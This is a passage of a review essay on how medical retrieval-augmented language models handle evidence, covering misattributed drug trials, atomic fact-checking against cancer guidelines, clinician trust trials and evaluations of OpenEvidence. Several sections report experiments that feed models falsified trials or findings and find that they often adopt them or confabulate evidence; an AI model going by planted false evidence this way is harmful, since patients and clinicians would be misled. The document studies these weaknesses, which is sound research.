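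Models with extra medical or biomedical training reached rates of up to 86.7%, and Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. The comparison of HuatuoGPT-o1 with Qwen suggests the same, though less clearly. Medical training may teach a model to produce a fluent clinical answer from any trial data it receives. This is conjecture, but a developer could test it by measuring the error in the same model before and after medical training.

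To find the cause, the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped attributing one drug's evidence to another, but they did not start giving correct answers or admitting that they had none. All the remaining failures were confabulations, in which the models made up the evidence. In the invented example, a model would make up a trial of X after the trial of Y was deleted.

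Trial data about another drug therefore seems to affect which error the model makes more than whether it makes one. If a developer only removed that data from the search results, the model would give an invented figure instead of a real one about the wrong drug. The invented figure might at least be easier to detect, because no document contains it.

Models also confuse drugs when they are given no documents. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 answers in which models had treated fictitious drugs as real. In 55 of them, at least some of the information belonged to a real drug, often one with a similar name. Drug names share endings by design, so a model can guess a new drug's properties from its name. When a search returns a trial of the similar drug, the document matches the guess, which may make the mistake more likely.

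Caruzzo and colleagues also measured the error in a RAG system already in use. They found it in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, or about 58. The rate was higher for recently approved drugs, at 13.6%. Few papers have been published about a new drug, so a search is more likely to return papers about older, related drugs. The model's training data also contains less about the new drug. These two explanations are hard to separate because both apply to the same drugs.

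### Checking which drug the evidence concerns

As a remedy, Caruzzo and colleagues propose checking whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human judgments, this check had 97.0% precision and 98.7% recall. If a system made the error in 78 of 1,000 answers, a check that performed as well as it did in the study would find 77 of the errors and raise two or three false alarms.

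A reviewer could look at that many flags. In the audit of published guidelines with Med-V1, by contrast, people confirmed only 32 of 100 flagged contradictions. Identifying the drug a trial tested is easier than judging whether a complex claim follows from an abstract. But precision also depends on how common the error is, so if a system made the error less often, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

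Evidence about another drug is sometimes the best available, and doctors reason from one member of a drug class to another. An answer that uses such evidence should explain that the trial tested the other drug and that nobody has yet shown the same effect for the drug in question. A check that blocked all such evidence would remove useful information along with the errors. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that medical answers can be literally accurate, draw on real sources and still mislead patients.

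The study covers drugs, but the same error can occur with diseases. A search for Lambert-Eaton syndrome will often return papers on myasthenia gravis, and a sentence such as "most patients have antibodies" could come from a paper on either disease. HEG-TKG made a related mistake when it cited a CIDP review for a statement about Guillain-Barré syndrome. It is still unknown how often a diagnosis is based on evidence about a lookalike disease.

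A check for diseases would also be harder to build. It would have to treat two names for one disease as the same and two subtypes as different, and a paper on a group of diseases may not apply to every member. A knowledge graph could help with the names. Ji and colleagues already add structured medical knowledge to their claim checks, because a passage can support a claim's wording even when the claim contradicts known facts, such as that a drug is unsafe for patients with a certain disease. But a graph is least likely to contain the newest drugs and diseases, which seem to be confused most often.

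### A false finding from a tool or a radiologist

The form of false evidence may also affect how models respond to it. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone and then received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. The strongest model gave up its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding was a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it was the output of an analysis tool. This may not mean that the model trusts radiologists more than tools, because the findings were also delivered differently. The radiologist's finding was ordinary prose in the prompt, while the tool's was structured data that the model received only if it called the tool, which one of the other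 models often didn't do. The strongest model also gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, so it may simply have ignored the tool. In one case, it first described a diaphragm as normal and then, after the false finding, described it as abnormal, citing the image. The researchers call the study a pilot because they had planned to test 251 cases, and with so few tested, its percentages are very uncertain.

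### How much of the evidence is false

GPT-4.1 resisted 12 of the 15 false statements in HEG-TKG, whereas the models in MedCounterFact mostly followed false trials. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain these seemingly conflicting results.

| Experiment | False material | What contradicted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEG-TKG | One statement among several hundred lines | Probably some of the other lines, and the model's training | Correct answer in 12 of 15 cases |
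| MedCounterFact | Every mention of the treatment | Only the model's training | Answers much like those for real trials |
| Imaging pilot, strongest model | One finding | The image and the model's own first answer | Correct answer abandoned in 10 of 13 cases for prose and 1 of 13 for tool output |

In HEG-TKG, the model could compare the false statement with the rest of its evidence, whereas in MedCounterFact the question and all the trials described the hammer as a treatment. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) includes an example from outside medicine in which GPT-4o misjudged a true claim when it had only a misleading document, and a supporting document helped it correct the mistake. This suggests that a single true document can make a difference, but it is only one example.

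The proportion of false text may matter less than whether anything contradicts it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies* describes a study by the Mount Sinai health system that sent more than a million prompts to nine LLMs. Some prompts contained real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, and several models treated false claims in the material as genuine medical guidance. A discharge summary rarely contains a second opinion on each recommendation, so a single false line may go uncontradicted even in a long document.

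Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested five LLMs on questions about medicines, using consumer information from Australia's drug regulator. According to Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, accuracy fell by up to 20% when the retrieved documents disagreed, and the systems combined the conflicting claims in their answers without pointing out the conflict.

The same essay explains why following the majority of documents is risky in medicine. The COURAGE trial challenged the routine use of stents, which hold narrowed arteries open, to treat stable angina, a form of chest pain. For years afterwards, a search would have found more papers in favour of stenting than against it. A model that followed the majority of papers could have missed the reversal unless it weighed the date and design of each study.

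### How familiar the fact is

A model should be more likely to reject a false statement when its training covered the subject well, as with the textbook facts in HEG-TKG's test. The deployed RAG system's higher error rate for recently approved drugs fits this explanation, but the shortage of papers about those drugs could also be the cause.

MedCounterFact is strong evidence that familiarity with a term alone gives models little protection against false evidence. The models had certainly learned more about heroin than about the nonsense word "blirbex", but they treated the two similarly when given the trials. Without the trials, they were more likely to recognise that an everyday object was out of place. They therefore had the relevant knowledge, but the trials largely stopped it from affecting their answers.

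*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, suggests that documents can affect even models that do not need them. On a set of health questions, retrieved text lowered the score of a model with 4 billion weights by 0.01 and the score of one with 33 billion by 0.10. The developers explain this by saying that a larger model can already answer most of the questions, so the text adds little and distracts it. If they are right, the text still influenced the larger model's answers, since otherwise its score would not have changed.

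When diagnosing, a model can also ignore true evidence because a case looks familiar. *MedEinst* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs an ordinary case with a similar one in which the deciding evidence points to a different disease. Leading models diagnosed the ordinary cases well but often kept the familiar diagnosis in the altered ones. The evidence in this benchmark is in the patient's description, not in a paper. A model might therefore accept a false trial of a hammer and still overlook a finding that rules out a common disease.

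Mo and colleagues' questions are about what a set of trials found, and the trials contain the complete answer. To make a diagnosis, a model must match many findings with many possible diseases, which leaves more room for it to rely on patterns from training. This difference could account for much of the contrast, but I know of no experiment here that isolates its effect.

### How the instruction is worded

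The experiments also gave the models different instructions. HEG-TKG's prompt encourages GPT-4.1 to add its own clinical knowledge, while MedCounterFact's prompts ask for an answer given the article summaries. Many RAG systems instruct the model to rely more heavily on the documents. For example, one prompt in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of health claims, tells the model to prioritise retrieved evidence over prior knowledge when the evidence is sufficient. This is sensible if the documents are sound, but it also tells the model to set aside the knowledge it would need to recognise a false document.

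Warnings help only a little. Mo and colleagues tested two measures stronger than the sceptical instruction on two small models. In one, another LLM inspected the trials and flagged anything absurd or dangerous. In the other, the model first answered without the trials, then received that answer together with them. Both measures made the models better at recognising the problem and slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the trials.

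Roy and colleagues saw larger changes when they told the imaging models to verify automated findings against the image. The share of cases in which the weakest model gave up its correct answer fell from 83.3% to 50.0%, and for another model it fell from 20.0% to zero. With so few cases, these differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Verification may also be easier with an image to check against, since a model given only false trials can compare them only with what it learned in training.

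The style of the evidence may affect models much as an instruction does. In the Mount Sinai study, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, models accepted false claims more readily when they were written in authoritative clinical prose, and adding most kinds of faulty argument made acceptance less likely. The trials in MedCounterFact read like journal articles because they were real articles with one term changed, while HEG-TKG's false statements were short lines from a graph. The imaging pilot also found more deference to prose than to structured data, though it could not separate the effect of style from that of source.

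These results suggest that a model is most likely to follow false evidence when no other document contradicts it, the model learned little about the subject in training, and the prompt instructs it to give the documents priority. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments varied all three conditions. A direct test would vary them together, using false statements about common and rare diseases, with and without the correct evidence, under one prompt that allows the model to use what it learned in training and another that forbids it.

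## Atomic fact-checking: linking each claim to a guideline passage for clinicians

A collection limited to clinical guidelines is less likely than web search results to contain a fraudulent trial or a paper on the wrong drug. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, September 2026) describes a system that checks an LLM's answer against such a collection one claim at a time. The system rewrites the claims that fail and links each claim to a guideline passage that the clinician can read.

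An atomic fact is the smallest statement in an answer that makes sense alone and that someone could verify, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". SourceCheckup grades much the same kind of statement.

### How the system checks an answer

The guidelines cover prostate and breast cancer. The system searches them in overlapping passages of 512 tokens, using an embedding model trained on PubMed abstracts. It works in five steps, with GPT-4o as the LLM in the main tests:

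1. GPT-4o answers the question with the seven closest passages in its prompt.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts.
3. The system retrieves seven passages for each fact, and GPT-4o labels the fact TRUE or FALSE.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each false fact and checks it again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrections.

The doctor's question also counts as a source. Otherwise GPT-4o might reject a correct statement about the patient's age because no guideline mentions him.

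In an invented example, a doctor asks GPT-4o about a 67-year-old man. His PSA, a blood protein that often rises in prostate cancer, is 9 ng/mL, and an MRI scan shows a lesion scored 4 on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion. GPT-4o answers that he most likely has prostate cancer and needs a biopsy. It adds that a Gleason score of 3+4, which describes how abnormal the tissue looks, would put the tumour in grade group 3.

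| Claim | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| His PSA is 9 ng/mL | The question gives the same value | Kept |
| PI-RADS 4 means that significant cancer is likely | A passage on MRI gives this definition | Kept |
| He needs a biopsy | A passage recommends one for lesions with this score | Kept |
| Gleason 3+4 is grade group 3 | A passage on grading puts 3+4 in group 2 | Rewritten as group 2 |
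| He most likely has prostate cancer | The MRI passage makes this plausible, but no passage is about him | Kept |

GPT-4o accepts the corrected fourth claim in the next round and rewrites the answer with grade group 2. The last claim, the diagnosis, matters most and has the weakest link to the guidelines.

### How many false claims it caught

Vladika and colleagues tested the system on 215 questions. They used 50 on prostate cancer to choose the prompts (the validation set) and 60 on prostate and breast cancer as a test set. Another 40 came from real cases at a tumour board, where specialists meet to discuss cancer patients, and 65 came from an existing set of neurology questions.

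| Result with GPT-4o | Validation | Test | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged claims that were really false | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The paper's abstract gives two figures that sound higher, "up to a 50% overall answer improvement" and an 80% detection rate for hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict established knowledge. The 50% means that 20 of the 40 tumour-board answers improved, not that answers became 50% better. The 80% comes from a different LLM, MedGemma 27B, on the validation questions. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions, 38% in the test set and 25% in the tumour-board cases. Hallucinations made up only 1–2% of the claims in these three sets, so each rate depends on a few errors, and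 the 38% is probably three out of eight.

The first row of the table matters most to a clinician. Outside the validation set, about half of the false claims passed the check. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false and the system catches and corrects five. The other five remain in the answer, each with a link to a guideline that makes it look better supported than before.

Adding worked examples to the prompts raised the detection rate from 44% to 78%, but the researchers had refined the prompts on those same questions, so the 78% was probably too optimistic. The rate was far lower on the test set and the neurology set, neither of which they had used for tuning. They argue that the system did not overfit because it did about as well on neurology as on the test set, but that comparison leaves out the tuning questions. Differences between the questions could explain part of the drop.

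The tumour-board answers had the most room for improvement. They contained about 13 claims each, compared with about seven in the test set, and GPT-4o flagged at least one claim in 80% of them. But when GPT-4o wrongly flagged a true claim in these answers, its rewrite made the claim false 17% of the time.

Some of the ratings are less certain than the table suggests. One medically trained scientist, supervised by Jan Peeken, who had written the prompts, judged the validation and tumour-board answers. Four doctors, all co-authors, judged the test set without seeing each other's ratings. They agreed unanimously in 85% of cases, but Fleiss' κ, a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.16. The researchers attribute the low value to how rarely GPT-4o's verdicts were wrong, which does lower κ. But the same figures imply that when one doctor thought GPT-4o had misjudged a claim, the other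 three rarely all agreed, so the number of errors GPT-4o missed is also uncertain.

### Small models gain more than large ones

The researchers also tested 16 LLMs on AMEGA, a benchmark of 20 patient cases with 135 questions and 1,337 predefined scoring criteria, using GPT-4o to score the answers. Fact-checking raised every model's score, and smaller models tended to gain more (the correlation between gain and the logarithm of model size was −0.754, P = 0.03). That P value implies the correlation was calculated from about eight models, presumably those with published sizes, so the trend is plausible but not firmly established.

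The researchers compared atomic fact-checking with self-refine, in which an LLM criticises and then revises its own answer without a new search for each claim. The table shows four of the eight models in that comparison.

| Model | First answer | After fact-checking | After self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
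| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Self-refine did significantly better than fact-checking for GPT-4o and significantly worse for MedGemma and Llama. The difference was not significant for the other five models. GPT-4o could apparently improve its answers most by revising them with information already in its weights or in the passages from the first search. Llama, with only 3 billion weights, gained little from such revision and much more from the new passages, which suggests that they contained information it lacked. This is consistent with signs in Kim and colleagues' experiment that a small model relies more on its documents.

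The absolute scores deserve less confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower starting score than Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller and older model. The researchers suspect that their prompts suited GPT models better, which would mean that the scores partly reflect how well the prompts fit each model.

Medical training had no consistent effect on fact-checking. On the validation questions, MedGemma caught 83% of false claims, compared with 46% for the general model it is based on. But OpenBioLLM caught 33%, compared with 61% for the general Llama 3. MedGemma improved the most answers (30%), but when it rewrote true claims that it had wrongly flagged, 44% became false.

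Fact-checking uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer, which makes it slower and more expensive. But unlike self-refine, it gives the clinician a guideline passage for each claim.

### Whether the passage on screen supports the claim

The system retrieves seven passages per claim and has to choose which to show. With the best of three methods, GPT-4o ranked the correct passage first in 75% of cases and among its top three in 91.9%. Showing only the first choice would therefore give the clinician the wrong passage for one claim in four. Showing three would mostly solve this, but the clinician would have more to read.

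Even a well-chosen passage may support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), LLMs had to back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. According to one LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, the quotations fully supported 76.3% of GPT-5.4's claims but only 38.9% of Claude Opus 5's. Nearly all the other claims were partly supported, usually because they added a detail that the quotation lacked. Judges also differed, with GPT-5-mini finding full support for 77.1% of its own claims and Grok 4.3 finding it for 65.9% of the same claims.

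A TRUE or FALSE label cannot express partial support. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that many medical claims are too vague for a single verdict and that the labels are partly subjective, so they would prefer fact-checking to be a dialogue with the user. For example, "He needs a biopsy" might be true for a fit man of 67 and false for a frail one with a few months to live. A doctor who sees only a TRUE label may not know that the claim depends on the patient's health, but can take this into account after reading the guideline passage.

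### What the check shows about the diagnosis

In the invented example, the passage on grading probably determined the final claim about the Gleason score, since the first answer contradicted the passage and GPT-4o changed it to fit. A rewritten claim is therefore good evidence that the sources affected the text, but it is not conclusive, because GPT-4o may have corrected the mistake from what it learned in training. A second run with an altered grading table would test this.

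When a claim passed unchanged, the system had only compared it with its passage, which it found in a search after GPT-4o wrote the first answer. GPT-4o already had seven passages when it wrote that answer, and these may have shaped it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a design that searches only after the LLM has answered, so a claim that passes unchanged there cannot have come from its passage.

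The diagnosis is even harder to trace, because every claim about PSA, MRI scores and biopsies can be correct without being the reason GPT-4o named prostate cancer.

The check also covers only claims in the answer. An inflamed prostate can raise PSA too, but if GPT-4o's answer omitted this, there would be no claim to check against the guidelines. The sources can change the diagnosis only if GPT-4o finds the diagnosis itself, or a claim it depends on, to be false. The study counts improved answers but does not report how often the diagnosis changed, which would be a simple measure of the sources' influence.

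### A randomised trial of trust

Vladika and colleagues cite a trial as evidence that clinicians value these links. In *Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust in large language model recommendations for oncology decision support* (2026), Adams, Marx and colleagues collected 7,476 ratings from 356 clinicians, 21 each, of their trust in AI treatment recommendations for cancer. The trial compared a baseline with several traditional ways of making AI advice transparent, and with recommendations split into single claims, each linked to its source guideline.

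Atomic fact-checking raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect size, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation), was 0.94, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating with fact-checking would be higher than a randomly chosen baseline rating about 75% of the time. The traditional methods also raised trust, with effect sizes between 0.25 and 0.50.

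The trial was large, and the effect is too big to be due to chance. Six of the trial's 11 authors also worked on the fact-checking system, so a replication by another group would be useful.

However, the trial's abstract reports results only for trust. It gives no figure for how often clinicians rejected wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether the extra trust is a benefit. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and the links raise trust equally in right and wrong ones. Clinicians would then trust about 60 of the right recommendations instead of 24, but also about seven of the wrong ones instead of three. If they used the passages to find errors, trust in the wrong recommendations should fall while trust in the right ones rises. Separate trust figures for right and wrong recommendations would show which happened.

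A smaller randomised study, *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), leaves the same question open. Thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows references in the text and previews of the source passages, on ten cancer cases. They rated UroBot higher for correct recommendations (73% against 50%) and for sources they could verify (84% against 35%). Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% did not exist or were out of date. But UroBot also searches guidelines before it answers, so its recommendations may have been better for that reason, and the study does not isolate the effect of showing sources. The published results also do not include how often the references helped a urologist catch an error.

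### Whether clinicians check the sources

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often clinicians open an AI system's citations, how long they take to check them, or whether the citations help them detect wrong advice. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of explanation.

The format of AI advice can affect whether radiologists detect its errors. In an experiment described in LMU München's *Medizinische Diagnosen*, 101 radiologists diagnosed real cases from scans, either alone or with one of three kinds of AI advice. Those given a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while those given a differential diagnosis were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. The explanations pointed to image features that a radiologist could see at once, whereas a guideline link takes the reader away from the patient's data.

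Other studies found that explanations raised trust without helping people judge the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment with nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool more whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker in people with clinical training but did not disappear. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research on clinicians that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight they give AI advice, but not necessarily how well they tell good advice from bad.

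One study suggests that supporting material can reassure doctors even when they take in little of it. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw a model's predictions for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and information on how the model had been validated. They considered the model more reliable after viewing this information, but most could not describe the validation. Doctors might react to guideline links in the same way, and their trust ratings would not show how little they had taken in.

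*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports more favourable results from a user study in nephrology and obstetrics. Clinicians tested the AI by clicking through to the evidence for its predictions, which raised their confidence in it. When they found something illogical, such as a risk attributed to a value of zero, their trust collapsed. So clinicians do check the evidence, at least in a study where it is one click away and concerns the patient they are assessing. They might find an irrelevant guideline passage harder to spot than a nonsensical number.

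Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed eight primary care physicians in the Netherlands and seven in the United States between February and June 2025 for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*. The doctors knew that LLMs make things up, and they described checking answers by comparing them with their own knowledge, rereading them, asking the LLM further questions, or relying on gut feeling.

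Some doctors also looked at the references. One Dutch doctor used the search tool Perplexity because it shows its sources, and he became suspicious of an answer when he saw that it cited a website he considered unreliable. He could judge the publisher this way without opening the page or comparing it with the claim. An American doctor objected that he would not keep an LLM's references but could always go back to a textbook. Another worried that doctors would get into the habit of accepting suggestions and miss the wrong ones.

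These accounts probably overstate how much the average doctor checks. All 15 doctors interviewed already used LLMs, a third had a major role or special expertise in IT, and the researchers recruited many of them through personal contacts and professional associations. People also tend to describe themselves as careful. Super and colleagues did not observe the doctors at work, so we cannot tell from the interviews how often the doctors opened a source.

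Lack of time is an obstacle to checking claims. Even at 30 seconds per claim, checking an answer with 13 claims, like those for the tumour board, would take more than six minutes. A doctor with a 15-minute appointment would probably check only one or two. The system could help by marking the claims it had rewritten and those with the weakest support.

To measure the benefit, researchers could give clinicians the same recommendations, some of them wrong, with and without linked passages, and record which links the clinicians open and which advice they reject. The study should include cases in which every claim is correct but the diagnosis is wrong, since checking each claim is least likely to help with those.

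One of the Dutch doctors described a check that could help in such a case. He had a very sick patient of about 60 and no idea what was wrong with her. With her consent, he asked an LLM, which suggested a rare systemic disease. He looked the disease up in his own guidebook and concluded that the LLM was right. He tested the diagnosis directly by comparing the patient with a description of the disease in a source the LLM had not chosen.

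## OpenEvidence: cited answers in daily clinical use

OpenEvidence is a commercial service that answers medical questions with references. Hundreds of thousands of American clinicians use it every month, while most of the systems described so far are research prototypes that few doctors have used. The company of the same name, founded in 2021, offers it free to verified health professionals and pays for it with advertising.

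### What the clinician sees

*OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review for librarians, describes the service's page, which has a single search bar. The user types a question in ordinary language, which can include the details of a patient with several conditions. The service returns a summary of the research, a linked reference list and a suggested follow-up question. An option called DeepConsult writes a longer report. When asked for a poem about medicine, the service returns only a notice that the question is out of scope.

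OpenEvidence has licensed content from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), the JAMA journals, the publisher Wiley, Cochrane and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which writes cancer guidelines. According to EMARKETER, the company claims that its service searches 35 million peer-reviewed publications, does not hallucinate, and gives no answer when there is no concrete evidence.

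Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, has also confirmed that the company trained its language model on the full text of NEJM. This makes citations to NEJM harder to interpret, because a trial's result could reach an answer through the search or the model's weights. Martyniuk and McNeil could not establish whether the company has trained the model on its other licensed content.

### What the company does not disclose

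The company has not published the system's architecture, base model or training process. *OpenEvidence: Enhancing Medical Student Clinical Rotations With AI but With Limitations* (2025) adds that the criteria for selecting sources are unclear. Some references had tags such as "New Research" or "Leading Journal", but the service applied them inconsistently. The company says the cited evidence informs the answer, which would mean that the system searches before it answers, but outsiders cannot check this.

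A reader of the Sensible Medicine essay on medical AI asked OpenEvidence how it searches and posted the reply. The reply describes a search in several stages that weighs study design, the credibility of the source and the date, and that points out disagreements in the literature. This description may be accurate, but OpenEvidence generated it, and an LLM can make up a plausible account of a search system as easily as a plausible reference. Documentation from the company would be much better evidence.

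The references also change over time. Martyniuk and McNeil gave DeepConsult the same query about cervical screening in April and May 2026. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23, but Martyniuk and McNeil do not say whether the advice changed. If it stayed the same, the ten additional papers were not needed to reach it, and if it changed, a doctor who had acted on the April report could not reproduce that report's advice in May. Either way, outsiders would struggle to run a counterfactual test on the service, because they cannot hold the search constant while removing one paper.

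### Who uses it, and for what

The most detailed figures on use come from a 2026 *JAMA* study described in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage*. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, made between January 2024 and June 2026. Active users rose from 355 in the first month to 703,265 in the last. OpenEvidence did not fund the study, but it supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors.

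Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of physicians' queries and 17.3% of nurse practitioners', compared with about a third for treatment and management in each group. Diagnosis is a minor use of the service, but the number of diagnostic queries is still large. Active users averaged 39.5 queries each in June 2026, or about 28 million altogether. If 14% of those were about diagnosis, the service answered nearly four million diagnostic questions that month.

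Physicians often asked about subjects outside their own field, which accounted for about 70% of surgeons' queries and 73% of anaesthetists'. A doctor is less likely to notice a wrong answer in an unfamiliar field and so depends more on the sources. These percentages may be less alarming than they sound, because surgical patients can also have diabetes and infections, and most queries outside a doctor's specialty were for basic information about a disease or drug.

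TechTarget's account of the study gives no figure for how often clinicians opened a reference. OpenEvidence could presumably count the clicks, and publishing that number would help to show whether clinicians use the references for more than reassurance.

Other evidence suggests that doctors use AI less regularly. In a survey of hospital doctors by Bagla and colleagues (2026), two-thirds used AI and tended to prefer a medical platform, but most used it for under a quarter of their patient encounters. In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) cites a randomised study in which one group of physicians could use any tool. They used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other external chatbots for 19.8%. The company presents this as a sign of trust, but by the same figures the physicians used no external chatbot for at least 57.9%.

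### The comparison in *Nature Medicine*

In June 2026, researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general-purpose models. The first two of their three tests were MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians' judgment. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the scores on both.

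| System | MedQA, 500 questions (% correct) | HealthBench, 500 items (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The third test used 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve clinicians rated the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. The general-purpose models again did better than the two clinical tools, which scored about as well as the AI overview at the top of a Google search.

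The third test, which used real questions and human raters, is the strongest of the three. On MedQA, OpenEvidence was only three questions behind Claude. On HealthBench, the gap was much wider, but a panel of three AI models graded the answers. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), peer reviewers objected that general-purpose models may have learned the benchmark answers in training and that this could bias the grading in their favour. The researchers added the third test in response.

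Those raters judged correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, but not citations. The study therefore doesn't show whether the references exist, support the text or influenced it. Answer accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the citations, since in the MedCite experiments the method with the less accurate answers had the better citations.

OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It accused the researchers of ignoring the contamination problem and failing to disclose a conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce it because the researchers published only some of the real questions. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests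 as the journal required.

The criticism of the benchmarks is reasonable, but it also applies to the company's later claims. In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If the questions have leaked into training data, a perfect score is weak evidence of medical ability. The same month, *Nature Medicine* published correspondence questioning whether such limited tests could support such broad conclusions, according to the summary in Exame's *Tecnologia na rotina médica* (2026).

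### A second comparison with the opposite result

For their preprint *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 practising physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For each pair, the physicians chose the better answer, or a tie, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

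The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence scored 24.7% for accuracy. On average, it won about 41% of the comparisons, lost about 17% and tied in the remaining 42%. Its largest lead, 38.8%, was for source quality.

That result is less informative than it sounds, because two-thirds of the physicians, including all those in the main analysis, saw the answers without citations. They must have judged source quality from the text alone, perhaps from mentions of trials and guidelines. The other third saw the citations and gave similar verdicts, but the median time for a comparison was 127 seconds, which is hardly enough to read two answers, let alone check their references. The physicians also agreed with each other on verifiability only slightly more than chance would predict (weighted kappa 0.09).

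OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. According to a report by the news site STAT, cited in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, the company approached a researcher about the study days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out. The preprint describes the company's part in collecting the data, and none of the preprint's authors works for OpenEvidence. Its second and last authors, Vishal Patel and Anupam Jena, also led the *JAMA* study of use.

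The choice of questions probably favoured OpenEvidence, which the company built for doctors who ask this kind of question. Its lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1% on HealthBench questions. The lead also shrank among physicians without an OpenEvidence account but did not disappear, so familiarity with the service cannot explain all of it.

Feng and colleagues also had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but ranked the others quite differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which gives some support to the reviewers' worry about AI graders in the *Nature Medicine* study.

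The two studies used different questions, raters and model versions, so both results could be correct. A doctor choosing a tool for its references can learn little from either. A more useful study would run SourceCheckup's procedure on the current service, with physicians reading the cited papers in full.

### Smaller studies, and a missing diagnosis

According to Exame, a review in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026 found 11 studies of OpenEvidence with promising results, but small samples and methods too different to compare easily. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, which is probably the preprint of this review, covers studies published between 2024 and 2026. Eight focused on OpenEvidence, and three used it as a comparison.

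Some of these studies were very small. In one from the Mayo Clinic, physicians rated the service's answers for five patient cases. The answers mostly confirmed what the physicians already planned to do.

*Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), a later study, is more relevant to diagnosis. In mid-2025, 11 clinicians in six countries put ten standard cases to OpenEvidence, beginning each prompt with their institution and country. The clinicians, who also co-wrote the study, rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate.

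Most of the references came from the United States, even when the prompt named another country, and none came from the Global South. For a child with a fever in Kenya, OpenEvidence did not list malaria among the possible diagnoses. Yet the clinicians outside the United States generally agreed that the references were appropriate to the case. A list of references can reflect the wrong population even when every paper on it is relevant and correctly cited.

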